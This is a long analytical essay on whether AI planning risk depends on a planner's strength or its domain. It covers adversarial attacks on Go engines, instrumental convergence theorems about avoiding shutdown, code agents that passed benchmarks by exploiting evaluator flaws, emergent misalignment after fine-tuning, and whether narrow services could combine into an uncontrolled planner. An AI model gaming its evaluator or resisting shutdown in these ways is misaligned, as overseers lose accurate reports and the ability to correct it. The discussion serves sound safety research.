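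Elo ratings measure average strength and can't represent a loop in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. By the Elo formula, a 97.3% win rate would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo. Worst-case strength is also harder to measure. A successful attack sets an upper limit on it, but a failed attack proves little, because someone may later train a better attacker.

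Search can leave such gaps because it relies largely on the engine's own evaluator to identify strong replies. This is true both of minimax, which plans for the opponent's best reply, and of AlphaZero's search, which favours strong replies. If the evaluator is wrong about rings, the search may discard the opponent's winning moves. Odds chess shows a different problem, because planning for the strongest opponent can waste chances against a weaker one.

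One interpretation is that these gaps reveal a shallow understanding of the game. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* notes that strong human players can beat the best programs. An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this interpretation. They changed the colour of one stone so that it no longer completed a ring. The change affected the score by at most one point and did not alter which groups would survive, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. A player who understood why groups survive would evaluate them almost the same.

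The forum post about Stockfish argues the opposite, that an engine with obvious gaps still beats everyone, and extends this view to AI in general. One reply adds that Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a long series of test games, and that detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra code. The gap persists partly because it has so little effect on results. A fortress usually turns a win into a draw, and the weaker side has to survive long enough to build one.

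Rings are more serious because an attacker can create them in game after game. Still, the comparison with people is not quite fair, because KataGo's network stayed fixed while the attacker practised against it. No human champion has faced that test, and a professional who lost to a ring would watch for the next one.

Both views seem partly right. KataGo plans extremely well in positions like those it has practised, and much worse in some others that follow the same rules. This contradicts a simple version of the scope reading, in which a planner is equally strong throughout its domain. But it doesn't establish the strength reading, because practice on the right positions improved KataGo's play a lot without any knowledge from outside the game.

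The gaps could also matter when one AI system scores another's work. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* argues that training would then reward a system for exploiting the scorer's mistakes instead of doing the task. A commenter doubted this was a serious problem and expected it mainly to make training somewhat less efficient. The Go results suggest that the danger is greatest when the scorer stays fixed. KataGo's attackers succeeded by practising against a frozen version of it, and they often failed against the next version until they trained again.

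## What keeps a system inside its domain?

The programs that beat KataGo used legal moves. A person who badly wanted to win could also bribe the opponent, distract them or switch off their computer. AlphaZero does none of these things because of the moves available to it, the simulator it plans with and the way it was trained.

- **Moves:** for chess, AlphaZero's policy output is a list of 4,672 numbers, 73 for each square. They cover every way a piece on that square might move: 56 moves along a line or diagonal, 8 knight's moves, and 9 ways for a pawn to become something other than a queen. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. None of the numbers stands for offering money.
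- **Simulator:** the search uses the rules of chess to work out what follows a move, and the rules lead only to other chess positions. The network's inputs describe the last eight positions and a few facts such as the number of moves played. They contain nothing about the opponent.
- **Training:** the version that Silver and colleagues described in 2017 learned chess from 44 million games against itself. Only events on the board affected the results, so no game could have taught it that people respond to money.

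For AlphaZero to bribe an opponent, a programmer would have to change its moves, its simulator and its training. If the programmer only added a 4,673rd output that transferred money, the search could not predict its effect and the network would not have been trained on it. If the programmer also wrote a simulator in which opponents sometimes resign after a payment, and trained AlphaZero in it, the search would make payments whenever they raised the chance of winning, because its selection rule treats a payment like any other move. This example is hypothetical, but researchers created AlphaTensor and AlphaDev in much the same way, by giving AlphaZero's method new moves and a new simulator.

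### Do chess programs have goals?

*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) argues that the best way to predict a very strong player's moves is to expect ones that lead to a win. People used to explain the moves of early chess programs by their quirks, such as moving the queen too often, but these explanations stopped working as the programs improved. Yudkowsky imagines a time machine that checks the future and outputs a move that leads to a win. He argues that someone without a computer should make the same prediction about a modern engine's next move as about the time machine's, because knowing of a systematic difference would mean knowing of a weakness in the engine.

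During AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, professionals thought some of its moves were mistakes because they didn't build a visible lead in territory. Before the fourth game, Yudkowsky explained that AlphaGo chose moves for the probability of winning, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. After AlphaGo lost that game, he added a warning that the loss partly undermined his account and that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", a stage he thought chess engines had passed years earlier.

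People can still predict some of the mistakes these systems make. For example, they can predict that Stockfish will overrate a fortress and that some versions of KataGo will neglect a ring of stones. In most positions, though, the best prediction a person can make unaided is that the system will play whatever leads to a win.

*Chess bots do not have goals* accepts this description only for legal chess moves. A chess bot doesn't look for more games to win, and it doesn't object when its opponent makes an illegal move. After training, it receives no reward for winning. More importantly, many goals would produce the same play. "Win by any means" and "win by legal moves" lead to the same move in every chess position and differ only in situations that never occurred in training, so training gives no reason to expect the first goal, which would lead to bribery.

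The post also claims that chess bots don't bait weaker opponents into mistakes. Leela's networks for odds games are an exception, because they learned to choose moves that are hard for people to answer. But they trained against imitations of human play, which supports the view that an engine's aims don't extend beyond its training.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the example of a chess engine to answer people who doubt that an AI system can pursue one aim through a long series of steps. The institute staff member who replied did not claim that a chess engine would try to win in the outside world.

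Much of this disagreement is about the word "goal". A chess engine has a goal in the sense that one aim predicts most of its choices among the available moves. There is no sign that this aim would carry over by itself to new kinds of action. In AlphaZero, the search takes its objective from the rules that score a finished game, so it could use a new action to pursue that objective once the simulator and the training covered that action. A network that plays without search has no separate objective to apply to a new option, and its chess moves alone don't show what it would do with one.

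### Keeping options open

An agent can rarely achieve much after somebody switches it off, and money and information help with most projects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would therefore pursue many of the same intermediate goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

Mild versions of this already appear in chess. In 2017, Stockfish's handmade evaluation included terms for mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and for trapped pieces. The rules don't reward mobility, but programmers included it because a player with more available moves is usually better placed to do whatever the game requires. Pieces that can make more moves also tend to be worth more. In the centre of an empty board, a queen has 27 moves, a rook 14, a bishop 13 and a knight 8. But extra options can also hurt. A losing player may try to give away every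 piece that can still move, because having no legal move is a draw if the king is not in check.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that agents tend to keep their options open under certain assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of situations, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent's goal consists of a reward for each situation, and it always acts in the best possible way for that goal.
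- The options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another. The copy may involve different situations, as long as they connect in the same way.

Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards, assign them to the situations in every possible way, and count each assignment as one goal. They prove that the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of these goals as the other action. Suppose going left leads to one final situation, going right leads to a choice between two, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. The highest reward is on the right in four of the six possible assignments, so going right is optimal for two thirds of the goals. If going right led to 1,000 final situations and going left still led to one, going right would be optimal for 99.9% of the goals. If going right led to 1,001 and going left to 1,000, the share would be only 50.02%.

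Being switched off is like taking a path that leads to only one final situation. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck at "game over", while a player who survives can reach thousands of other situations. Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding immediate death is therefore better for most goals, if only the long-run average reward matters. Most of these goals have nothing to do with the game's normal score.

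One definition of power is, roughly, the best reward an agent can expect to achieve, averaged over many goals. If each final situation has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent with one option gets 1/2 on average, an agent with two gets 2/3, and an agent with n gets n/(n + 1). The benefit of each extra option shrinks quickly, and the 1,001st adds only about a millionth. So even if more power helps with most goals, the benefit may be too small to justify much effort or risk.

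In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also argues that a case for an AI takeover has to show that AI systems would seek power even at catastrophic cost to humanity, and that the theorems don't show this. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when this would disempower anyone. They also note that designers try to choose good rewards rather than random ones, and that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli later studied a wider range of decision-makers, including some that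 learn from experience and some that choose at random.

Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how one counts situations. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Designers could then make an agent safe by adding states to its model. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is also a poor reason to expect an agent to resist shutdown. This objection seems strong, and it also applies to measures of optimization power.

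Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea of instrumental convergence with fewer assumptions about the environment and the agent's goals. He shows that power is useful for most randomly chosen goals, but also that many options can't be ranked by power unless we know what the agent wants. In chess, trading a bishop for a knight removes some options and adds others, so mobility alone may not determine whether to make the trade. He expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

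All of these results concern power over the situations in a planner's model. AlphaZero's model contains only chess positions, so it can keep its options open by keeping its pieces mobile, but not by acquiring money or more computers. A planner whose model included bank accounts and data centres could apply the same reasoning to them.

### Three kinds of boundary

A boundary can come from a system's design, from its training, or from restrictions that people add afterwards.

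| Boundary | What sets it | AlphaZero | A general model working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | The available actions and the simulator | Legal moves and exact rules | Very little, because text and code can express almost any action |
| Learned | The training data and rewards | Skill in positions that self-play reaches | Knowledge and habits from very broad data |
| Imposed | Permissions and human approval | Unnecessary for playing chess | Limits on the files, accounts and tools it may use |

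AlphaZero's built-in boundary is tight enough to prevent bribery on its own. A general model depends much more on learned and imposed boundaries.

### The circuit that became a radio

A short list of possible outputs, like a chess engine's, is only reassuring if people also know what each output does.

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an experiment in which a computer designed electronic circuits by evolution. It tested a set of circuits, favoured the best ones, combined their designs and repeated the process. Its only actions were to open and close switches between ten transistors on a circuit board. The task was to make an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls regularly, that ran at 25,000 cycles per second. The computer set up each design on the real board and measured its output for two thousandths of a second.

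Random arrangements of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded circuits for producing a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits did not oscillate steadily but had apparently picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were stable enough during the short measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, although nobody had intended them to.

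The circuits also relied on other things in the room. Some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured them. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

None of this required planning. The evolutionary search had no model of radio waves and took only actions on its list, but on a real circuit board those actions had effects that the experimenters hadn't considered. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation would have ruled this out, because its designers have to specify in advance how the environment can affect a circuit. AlphaZero's search is confined in the same way, since its simulated moves have only the effects that the rules of chess give them. Russell similarly contrasts the simulated Go board with the real world, where he sees very little chance that people can specify their objectives completely.

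### Code that fooled its evaluator

AlphaDev chose from a fixed list of instructions, but its researchers timed some programs on real processors. When an evaluator runs on a real computer, the evaluator's code becomes part of the environment, and a search may find a way to exploit that code.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside testers could not confirm these figures (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Sakana AI then admitted that its system had sometimes bypassed the check for correct answers by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluator.

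Other researchers found the same problem. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which revises a widely used set of such programming tasks, lists several ways to score without doing the work. A program can call an existing library instead of using new code, or contain new code that it never runs. It can also do nothing, if the evaluator reads the answer from memory that still holds the correct result. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) describes programs that passed the benchmark's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

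Better checks help. In *Kevin* (2025), researchers trained a language model by trial and error on 180 of these tasks. Exploits were common, such as copying the reference program instead of writing a new one. The researchers studied these exploits and added strict rules against them, and the trained model produced correct programs 82% of the time, up from 56% before training. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses another safeguard: it judges the code on separate tasks that the agents can't optimize against.

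These systems stayed within their assigned activity, writing code. But code can do far more than speed up one calculation, and the evaluators could not always distinguish a real speedup from code that did something else. More searching makes this problem worse, because one program with a falsely high score can outrank thousands of correctly scored ones. Chess leaves much less room for such errors, because the program checks for a win using the same rules that define one.

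### What training leaves in

Training data can limit a system even when its design allows almost any action. A commenter on *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that AlphaGo learned almost nothing about its opponents, whereas language models learn a great deal about people from text. The commenter cites GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had learned to win users' approval by flattering them.

Developers can try to tighten this boundary by leaving some data, such as material about cyberattacks, out of training. But a general model may be able to work out much of what is missing, because attacking software requires much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

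Removing data should work better for isolated facts that a model can't infer from the rest of its training. A chess network is the extreme case, because its training contained nothing about hacking and no programming from which to infer how hacking works.

Narrow training can also have broad effects on a general model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the trained model's answers were harmful or hostile, such as the claim that AI should enslave people. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something more general from the apparent deception, since the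 insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change.

Narrow training does not confine a general model to a narrow domain, since it can also alter what the model has learned about other domains. This could not happen to AlphaZero, because its network had learned nothing outside its game.

The result also complicates part of Thorstad's argument. He describes a simple agent that had learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to become less likely as systems learn from broader data, and notes that language models can already explain why hoarding the keys is a mistake. GPT-4o had very broad training, yet 6,000 examples changed its answers on unrelated subjects. But giving hostile answers is far from making a sustained effort to gain power, so the experiment doesn't show the extreme misalignment that Thorstad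 doubts.

### Permissions and off switches

AlphaZero has no move for offering a bribe and cannot represent one. An agent that merely lacks permission to use a bank account, however, may still know what the account is and predict what a payment would achieve, so the restriction depends on how well people and software enforce it. General agents have sometimes acted outside their assigned tasks or test environments.

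An off switch is also an imposed boundary. Russell proposes that designers leave a machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them use the switch. Their attempt to turn it off is evidence that it was about to do something they would not like. This reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain that it knows what they want.

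## Can many narrow systems add up to a general planner?

Neither AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, nor a purchasing program could look for a drug and buy the ingredients on its own. A third program that calls both could do this without enlarging the domain of either. Since 2019, researchers have argued over whether narrow systems could together do everything a general agent could, and where the long-range planning would happen if they did.

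### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected AI to keep developing as a growing collection of services. Most earlier writing on superintelligence had pictured a single agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. A service performs a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service, for example, takes in text, outputs a translation and then stops. It may need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but that knowledge doesn't give it a goal to pursue after the translation is finished.

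No fixed collection of services covers every task, so Drexler's model depends on services that develop new services. They would interpret a request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, build and test it, and improve it after people start using it. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. When someone requests a task that no tile covers, the development services make a new tile. The collection is then general, although no single service has to be. AI research also consists of tasks, so services could speed up AI development without any system rewriting itself.

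People often assume that stronger optimization makes an AI system more capable in every direction, and so more dangerous. Drexler argues that optimizing a system for one task can do the opposite. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a bus will never set a speed record. His argument requires a bounded objective that also counts costs, which we can write as:

score = quality of the result − cost of resources − cost of side effects

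Suppose two translation systems both score 90 for quality, and each loses points for the resources it uses. The first loses 10. The second loses 25 because it also builds a model of its users' finances, which does nothing for the translation. Their total scores are 80 and 65, so the harder the designers optimize, the more reliably they will reject the second system. Drexler likewise argues that well-optimized parts will have no spare capacity to think about world domination.

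This seems right for tasks in which long-range planning is useless. But if the extra modelling raised the second system's quality by 20 points, its score would be 85 and the same optimization would select it. The argument also holds only if designers count side effects against a system, and a company may have little reason to count those that affect other people.

Drexler concludes that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" because services could do the same work, people could test the parts separately, and competing services could check one another. He still expects somebody to build such agents unless others actively prevent it, partly because good AI services would make them easier to build.

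He also expects people to keep control of strategy. In missile defence or high-speed trading, a slow decision can be worthless, so competition pushes people to hand control to AI systems. But long-term strategy usually leaves time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer people excellent options to choose from.

### Why general agents might outcompete services

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought that more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

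One of Ngo's reasons is that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his reply, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and changed as he wrote. It's hard to see how a service for understanding ideas would pass all of that to a service for writing essays. Ngo accepts that an AGI might have modules, but he expects training to find better divisions than people can design, or even understand. If the parts no longer perform specific, known tasks, calling them services means little, because each lobe of a human brain would also count as a service.

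Ngo also points out that people use mostly the same mental abilities for all their tasks. If many services need the same abilities, merging the services may be more efficient, especially if the merged system can learn a new task quickly without retraining.

Drexler relies on the advantages of specialisation. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers because each can learn and work without knowing most of what the others know. He also describes a translation network with thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that selected several of them for each fragment of a sentence. The experts specialised during training, without anyone specifying how. This is good evidence that dividing labour helps, but it also supports Ngo, because the divisions came from training and were peculiar.

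The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized *Reframing Superintelligence* and added his own doubts. He expected services to come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and to need less computation. But he thought deep learning had shown that training one system on a whole task, from input to output, eventually beats assembling one from designed parts. This had already happened in computer vision and language, so he expected a single AGI agent to outperform services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

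Training one network on a whole task doesn't necessarily produce a general system, however. AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein shapes from amino acid sequences in one network, and it is still narrow. Shah's examples are therefore stronger evidence for training one network on a whole task than for using one system for every task.

Shah also questioned whether it is reassuring that a finished service can stop learning. An agent with memory may still plan while it is in use, even if its weights never change. The Sokoban network, which improved its routes when researchers made it wait, is a small example.

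### Tools that become agents

A separate objection concerns the people who use the services. A route-finding program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. A self-driving car could make the same calculation and then drive the route. The essayist Gwern calls the first kind of system a tool and the second an agent, and argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, for two reasons, that agents will tend to replace tools.

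The economic reason for removing people is that they slow the process down. If human approval accounts for half the delay in a trading system, making everything else instant would only double its speed. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players use engines to help choose moves. At first, players contributed a lot by deciding which engine suggestion to follow. As the engines improved, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more of the games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

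The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. A program might learn from a fixed list of molecules which ones make useful drugs, while an agent could choose to test the molecules that would teach it the most. Gwern also argues that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can choose to only answer questions, as a tool does. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

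The proof compares the best possible systems and ignores the resources needed to build them. An agent with the option to act may need far more training before it learns not to use that option. Gwern's argument is also stronger against AI without actions than against Drexler's model, which allows services to be agents. A program that chooses the next 50 molecules to test and then stops could be a bounded service.

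### A drug project, joint by joint

Suppose a company wants a small protein that attaches to a disease protein and blocks it. It has four narrow systems.

| System | Input | Output | Decision left to somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure predictor | The disease protein's sequence | A likely shape, with confidence scores | Whether to trust a doubtful region or pay to measure it |
| Designer | The shape and a site to attach to | 100 candidate proteins | Which 20 to test |
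| Laboratory scheduler | A list of experiments | Times on the laboratory's machines | Which experiments are worth doing |
| Purchaser | A shopping list and a budget | Orders and delivery dates | Whether to buy materials before knowing if they will be needed |

Somebody also has to choose the disease protein and decide what to do after the tests. If two of the 20 candidates attach weakly, the company could improve those two, try another site or give up on the target. None of the four systems can make that choice, because none represents the whole project.

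A programmer could write fixed rules for passing results from one system to the next, such as always testing the 20 candidates with the highest scores. The programmer would then have done the long-range planning in advance, and the project would go badly when something unexpected happened. A scientist could instead make each decision as it comes up, using the four systems as tools. Or the company could give the decisions to a general model, which would then be the coordinator.

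The coordinator plans by choosing calls to the four systems and simulating the results from its knowledge of what they are likely to return. There are 4^10, or about a million, ways to assign ten successive calls to the systems, before counting the different inputs. Each narrow system handles one call at a time. Suppose the coordinator orders a chemical in week 1 because it takes six weeks to arrive and an experiment in week 7 will probably need it. The purchaser receives an ordinary order and the scheduler receives an ordinary booking, so only the coordinator has the seven-week plan that connects them.

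AlphaZero's search builds long lines of play from a network's evaluations of single positions. A coordinator that combines narrow systems in a similar way needs information about what each system can do and how often it is wrong, and some way to judge whether the project is going well. It can use a protein-folding system without any knowledge of how proteins fold.

Ngo argued that an "overseer" able to combine modules for new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to work for long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. Even if every module were naturally bounded, the overseer might not be, and it could use the modules to pursue any goal of its own. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. They would then disagree mainly about how well the divided version could compete.

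Drexler's chapter on biomedical research proposes something like this, with different systems handling resource allocation, project management and the review of competing proposals, while people and regulators stay in charge of experiments on living subjects. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as one task for one system to learn. His later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, describes the general pattern: several AI systems propose competing plans, people choose among them, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, and others monitor the results.

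This arrangement still involves long-range planning, since a ten-year research plan covers ten years no matter what proposes it. But the system that writes the plan would not approve it or carry it out.

Wei Dai, a commenter on Shah's summary, tested this idea with the example of asking a bounded planning service for a plan to cure cancer. The service might finish in a minute, but Wei Dai asked why that would stop it from returning a plan that causes human extinction or includes deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would belong to the plan, not the service. He thought this made them easier to deal with, because people can read a plan and ask for a sensible interpretation of their request, but he admitted that he couldn't fully explain why. Wei Dai worried that somebody in a hurry would remove the steps meant for human readers and send the plans straight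 to machines.

Dai seems right on the specific point that limiting how long a planner runs does not limit how far its plans reach. Drexler's arrangement depends on people reading the plans and being able to understand them. *LLMs as a planning overhang* makes the related point that language models used only as tools may be harmless by themselves, but whoever later builds an agent can use them to make it a stronger planner.

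### How much would removing people save?

The pressure to remove people from the handoffs between systems depends on how much of the total time is spent waiting for their decisions. Suppose one round of the drug project takes 100 days: 60 for laboratory work, 35 for computing and planning, and 5 waiting for people to decide. If AI makes the computing and planning 100 times faster, the round takes about 65 days. Removing the people would then save less than 8% of the time, which is a poor reason to give up control of an expensive project.

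In a project without laboratory work, however, the same speed-up cuts the 35 days of computing and 5 days of decisions to 5.35 days in total, and people's decisions take up 93% of that time. Gwern's economic argument is therefore much stronger for trading and software than for drug testing, where Drexler's expectation that people will keep the strategic decisions is more plausible.

Ngo imagines a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on another system's way of carrying it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and could end up with one combined system pursuing an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

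### General models change the economics

Drexler published his report shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early general language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written four years later, argues that the report missed how such models would change the cost of specialisation. If training a system from scratch for each task costs $1 trillion, automating ten tasks costs $10 trillion, and companies will automate them slowly, one at a time. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion.

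The figures are invented, but the argument explains why so many AI services now come from a few general models. It also allows for specialized models, because a large general model is expensive to run and a company that needs only translation may prefer a smaller model adapted to that task. But running a company probably requires so many abilities that narrowing the model would not be worth the savings.

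Drexler has since written that he "had no idea" how strong and general language models would become, but he thinks his broader picture still holds. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025), he argues that being a generalist is becoming a specialised role. Large models would interpret requests, track context and delegate, while smaller models would do most of the detailed work.

His economic argument starts from the cost of training. The computation needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, and developers usually increase both together. A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore needs about a hundredth of the computation. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could pay for 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion.

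But if developers trained those 100 models separately, each would have to learn language and basic facts again, which is the waste the critique describes. Drexler also acknowledges that specialist models need training data and tests that only experts in their fields can prepare, and that somebody has to manage the connections between the models. He expects AI systems to take over much of this work.

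He also recognizes that the planning could end up in an orchestrating model, which he writes "could direct enormous AI resources while in itself having minimal capabilities". The model would need enough knowledge to make the right requests, but other systems could supply most of the answers. He hopes people can use this division for control, by limiting the orchestrator's knowledge and its access to specialist systems.

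### Systems that coordinate scientific tools

Many published systems now look like the drug example with a language model as the coordinator. An early one was ChemCrow, in which GPT-4 directed 18 chemistry tools. *Beyond SMILES* (2026) lists it along with ChatInvent, which the drug company AstraZeneca uses. Biomni, which Drexler cites to support his view, connects a language model to 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

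*El Agente Fármaco* (Müller, Vakili and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that is given a drug discovery goal in everyday words. The model chooses tools that generate molecules, predict their properties and find compounds for sale, then reviews the results and adjusts the next steps. The researchers compared it with an earlier project led by human experts. The model's candidates were chemically different from the experts' and had competitive docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits its target. The model's candidates also scored higher on a calculated measure of resemblance to successful drugs.

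All of these scores come from computer models, so they don't show that the molecules work. The researchers also specified the selection criteria, and a system that follows explicit criteria should do well on them. *Democratizing Drug Discovery with an Orchestrated, Knowledge-Driven Multi-Agent Team* (2025) describes agents that cover everything from choosing a target to improving a molecule, and it calls laboratory tests indispensable. A human user steers that system with instructions in ordinary language.

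The coordinator can be a small model. In *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist*, Liang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained compact language models to plan calls to 18 drug discovery tools. They used 1,263 requests, chosen to cover the possible paths through a map of the workflow, and paired each with a plan that people had refined. This is close to what Drexler had in mind, since the coordinator is itself a specialist. Training on these requests probably limits the planner to workflows like those on the map. *SciOrch* (2026) goes further and trains a small model to direct much larger ones on scientific questions.

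*DrugCoding* (2026), which presents another system of this type, reports that existing agents still struggle to plan complex tasks on their own, choose the right specialist model and carry out long calculations reliably. Better specialist models alone would not solve the problems of planning and model choice.

### Which forecasts held?

Drexler was right that people would get broad abilities by connecting many systems, and that specialists would remain useful. General models still can't match Stockfish at chess, and drug discovery agents call separate programs to predict how molecules behave. But he expected the breadth to come mostly from combining systems, while in systems such as El Agente Fármaco and Biomni, much of it comes from a single central general model.

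Drexler was also too confident about how strongly efficiency would favour specialists. He wrote that an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path". People now use the same general models to translate, summarise documents, answer medical questions and write code, all of which once needed separate systems. Ngo's point about reusing the same abilities explains this well, as does Shah's expectation that unified systems would overtake structured ones. General models have even taken over some work from specialised search systems. For example, AlphaEvolve improved on AlphaTensor in matrix multiplication.

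Shah's forecast has not held everywhere. Specialised networks still dominate protein structure prediction, probably because they learn from data that has little to do with text. Ngo's expectation about learned connections is only partly confirmed, since most coordinators still communicate with their tools through human-readable text and code. But an early version of the chess model QUEEN played far better with direct access to a chess network than with the board described in words, which shows that a learned connection can carry much more information than text.

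Gwern's prediction that tools would become agents has largely come true for general models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that AI companies are making their models more agentic because customers want agents. AlphaFold has remained a tool, but agents now use tools like it, so the combined system can act even though the predictor can't. This partly counts against Drexler's claim that general agents would offer no compelling value. It does so only partly because the agents he had in mind modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals, whereas most commercial agents receive a task and stop when they finish it.

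Some researchers think that general intelligence could still appear first in a group of agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call this "patchwork AGI" and cite Drexler's model as a precedent. In their example, one agent delegates parts of a financial report to others that search for news, extract figures from company filings and run calculations, then combines the results. No single agent could have written the report. They suggest that such a network could improve suddenly if it got a better orchestrator. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) uses a theoretical model to reach a similar conclusion, that improving only the coordination between agents can give the group new abilities that tests of the individual agents won't detect.

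Tomašev and colleagues also ask who sets the objectives. They would still count a network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if people did narrow jobs inside it, such as physical work, while the AI agents chose the goals and coordinated everything. By that standard, a drug discovery system whose user chooses the disease and the selection criteria doesn't qualify, no matter how many tools it directs.

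The case for patchwork AGI rests partly on the limits of individual agents. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote in December 2025, most models had time horizons of under three hours on software tasks. METR's latest figure is 27 hours, and although it comes from a different set of tasks, single agents have clearly improved fast. As they improve, fewer tasks require a group. Improvement also makes a general model a better coordinator, so it could strengthen groups too.

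## Which risks depend on a planner's strength, and which on its scope?

A narrow system such as a chess engine is safe on both readings. On the strength reading, this is because it plans too poorly to achieve much outside a simple, well-defined environment. On the scope reading, it may plan very well, but nothing dangerous is within its reach. The two readings therefore lead to different expectations about systems with wider domains.

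### Two arguments for the safety of narrow systems

The argument from weakness goes like this:

1. Planning well in the world takes broad knowledge of it.
2. A system gains that knowledge gradually, through wider training.
3. Its plans therefore improve gradually as its scope widens.
4. People will see mildly harmful plans before catastrophic ones, and will have time to respond.

The argument from confinement starts from the opposite premise:

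1. A narrow system can already plan very well.
2. It does little harm because its actions and its simulator leave out almost everything that people care about.
3. The same planning will work on whatever new situations and actions somebody adds.
4. One change to the boundary could therefore make a harmless system dangerous, with little warning.

The argument from weakness makes the doubtful assumption that if planners improve gradually, the danger will also grow gradually. A planner that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step plan about once in 200 attempts. At 95% it succeeds about once in 13, and at 99% about three times in five. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden change in what long plans achieve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment, the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might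 change suddenly with scale".

The third step of the argument from confinement is the weakest. When researchers moved AlphaZero's method to new domains, they had to replace the simulator and the objective and retrain the network. Nobody can write down the rules of the world the way they can for chess, so connecting Stockfish to the internet would not make it dangerous.

The third step is much more plausible for a general model, which has already learned a rough simulator of the world from text. Giving it a password may be enough to widen its boundary, and how much danger that adds depends on how well the model plans. A large, sudden increase in danger therefore requires a system that already plans well in a wide range of situations and is limited only by its permissions.

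### Four systems

Such systems can cause three kinds of harm. The first is misuse, where a person deliberately uses a system to hurt others. The second comes from a wrongly specified objective, where the system scores well on a measure that doesn't match what people wanted. The third is loss of control, where people can no longer correct the system or switch it off.

| System | Strength | Scope |
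|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Beats every person, with gaps in unusual positions | Legal moves on a chessboard |
| Protein design tool | Finds working designs far more often than older methods, though by search and not by planning | Amino acid sequences, which people then have to make and test |
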